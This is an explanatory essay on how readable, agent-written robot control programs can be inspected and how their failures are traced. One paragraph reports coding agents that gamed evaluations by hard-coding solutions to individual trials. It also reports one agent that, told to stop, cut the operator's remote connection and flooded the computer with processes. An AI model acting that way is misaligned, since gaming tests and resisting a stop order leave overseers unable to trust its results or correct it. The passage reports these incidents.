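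A readable program can detect simple objects. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm a detector with no trained parts. It finds patches of a given colour and measures their height with a depth camera. The agent sets the limits of the colour range from the live image, so "blue cup" means a patch within stated limits, which anyone can check. The system completed 30 of 45 trials with toy cups, rings and shaped blocks. The method suits toys that each have a single bright colour, but would be little use for finding a white cup among white plates. A language model also controlled the system throughout, using images to choose what to do.

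Removing the specialist networks can even enlarge the opaque part. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) withheld both depth images and vision modules, so the agent had to pick out points in the camera images itself. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. But a general-purpose language model then has to recognize the cup from pixels, and that model is far larger than a network that only finds objects.

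### Long programs by an opaque author

RHO's program for LIBERO grew from 427 lines in the second generation to 2,016 in the thirty-second. Much of the growth came from entries in a list of grasping positions and branches for particular kinds of object. In Bashir and colleagues' user studies, adding a dozen lines of useless code lowered people's ratings. Elmaaroufi and colleagues describe their repositories as highly interpretable, but none of their four research questions concerns whether people understand the repositories. Separate files and named functions should help a reader who only needs to follow one part.

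Many of the numbers in the code came from trial and error in the simulator, such as the score below which the program tries a different detector and how far the gripper should close. As with the spiral search that Alt tuned, the code does not show why it uses these values.

RHO's software saves accepted versions from the search with their ancestry and keeps the results of rejected attempts, so an engineer can find the edit that introduced a rule and the failures that preceded it. But the engineer can't tell from this record why the coding agent wrote that rule rather than another. The agent relies on a language model, and any explanation the model generates may be plausible without reflecting how it produced the rule.

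The agents that write these programs are themselves opaque, which has practical consequences. In early experiments, agents cheated by hard-coding the solutions to individual trials. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer with processes. They now keep the agents away from the scoring software. A reader can at least spot a hard-coded solution in a program, whereas Zhou and colleagues had to move objects around to discover that VLAs were repeating movements from training.

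### Whether faults can be traced to one module

Defenders of mixed systems can argue that even if some modules are opaque, an engineer can at least find out which module caused a failure. RHO's worst result on LIBERO-PRO tests this claim. Its program failed in 439 of 500 trials with swapped positions in the object group, and Elmaaroufi and colleagues traced the failures through the code.

The vision networks had found the moved objects, with scores above 0.94. In 325 of the failures, the gripper missed the object, but a checking routine still returned "lifted". The routine had searched for the object again and accepted a different object or visual noise near the gripper, with a score of about 0.02. The robot then moved its empty gripper to the basket and opened it. In the other 114 failures, the program used up its 12 attempts on a list of grasping positions that suited the object's position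 during training.

This readable program had much the same weakness as π0.5, because its movements were fitted to the training positions. Grant and colleagues needed thousands of hours of computing to find the cause inside π0.5, whereas the program's faulty list is visible in its source code. The checking routine also shows Harnad's problem on a small scale. A reader would take "lifted" to mean that the object was in the air, but in the code it could mean merely that a network had found a very poor match near the gripper.

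The checking routine explains why the robot carried on, but not why the gripper missed. The program also doesn't explain why Contact-GraspNet's confidence fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 when the object moved. Engineers could test the diagnosis by making the routine reject low scores and rerunning the same trials. If the diagnosis is right, the robot should notice its empty gripper and try again, though it may keep missing.

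Merler and colleagues report a repair that comes closer to such a test. In one task, a robot had to fetch a block that was hard to reach, and some arrangements had a spare block on a distant table. A coding agent added a rule telling the robot to go for the spare after failed attempts at the first block. The number of arrangements solved rose from 15 to 56 out of the same 100, with none lost. After further edits, the program solved all 80 arrangements that had a spare but only three of the 20 that didn't, as one would expect if the rule was responsible for the successes. This is strong evidence that engineers can tie a success or failure to a particular rule. However, the program received exact object positions and contained no neural networks, so its task was easier than that of a robot that relies on vision.

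In a mixed system, a failure may also come from the way two modules interact. Elmaaroufi and colleagues point out that changing the frame of reference in a grasping function can silently break a later check, and Fu and colleagues mention correct programs that fail because errors in perception and control add up. Suppose a gripper can tolerate an error of 8 millimetres. If the vision network is off by 5 millimetres and the arm is off by another 5 in the same direction, the total error is 10 millimetres and the robot misses the cup, even though each module would pass its own test.
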